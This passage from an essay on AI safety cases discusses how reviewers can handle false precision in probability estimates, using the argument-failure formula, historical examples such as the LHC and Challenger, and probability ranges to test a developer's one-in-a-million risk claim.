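Many people will object that figures such as 2 percent and 10 percent are guesses, and that multiplying them makes them look like measurements. Very small numbers deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. It argues that such a figure is not robust, because the chance that the figure is wrong is much larger. The argument-failure formula is partly a remedy for this false precision.

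But someone could also misuse the formula by inventing a 1 percent doubt about anything they dislike. Ord and colleagues consider whether their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster. By the same standard, a reviewer who claims a 2 percent doubt about a sandbox should be able to say what might be wrong with it, for example that nobody has listed the services it can contact.

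The developers of these methods partly accept the objection. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 earlier proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case, which found that each could give implausible results. They usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers when weighing evidence. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers for their hacking example, but thought the attempt improved the safety case.

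A developer has to decide whether to run the model, and that decision implies some view of the risk even if nobody writes it down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned NASA before Challenger's last launch had no large statistical trials to draw on, and the people deciding whether to launch had only rough judgments to use.

Reviewers can avoid most of the false precision by using ranges. Suppose they agree only that the chance of an unsound argument is between 0.5 and 10 percent, and that the chance of harm in that case is between 1 and 50 percent. The probability of harm is then between about 0.005 and 5 percent. This range is wide, but even its lower end is about 50 times the developer's one in a million, so the reviewers can reject that figure without agreeing on another. If they would accept a risk of one in 1,000, the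 range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, and they need better evidence that the argument is sound or another safeguard that would still work if it isn't.
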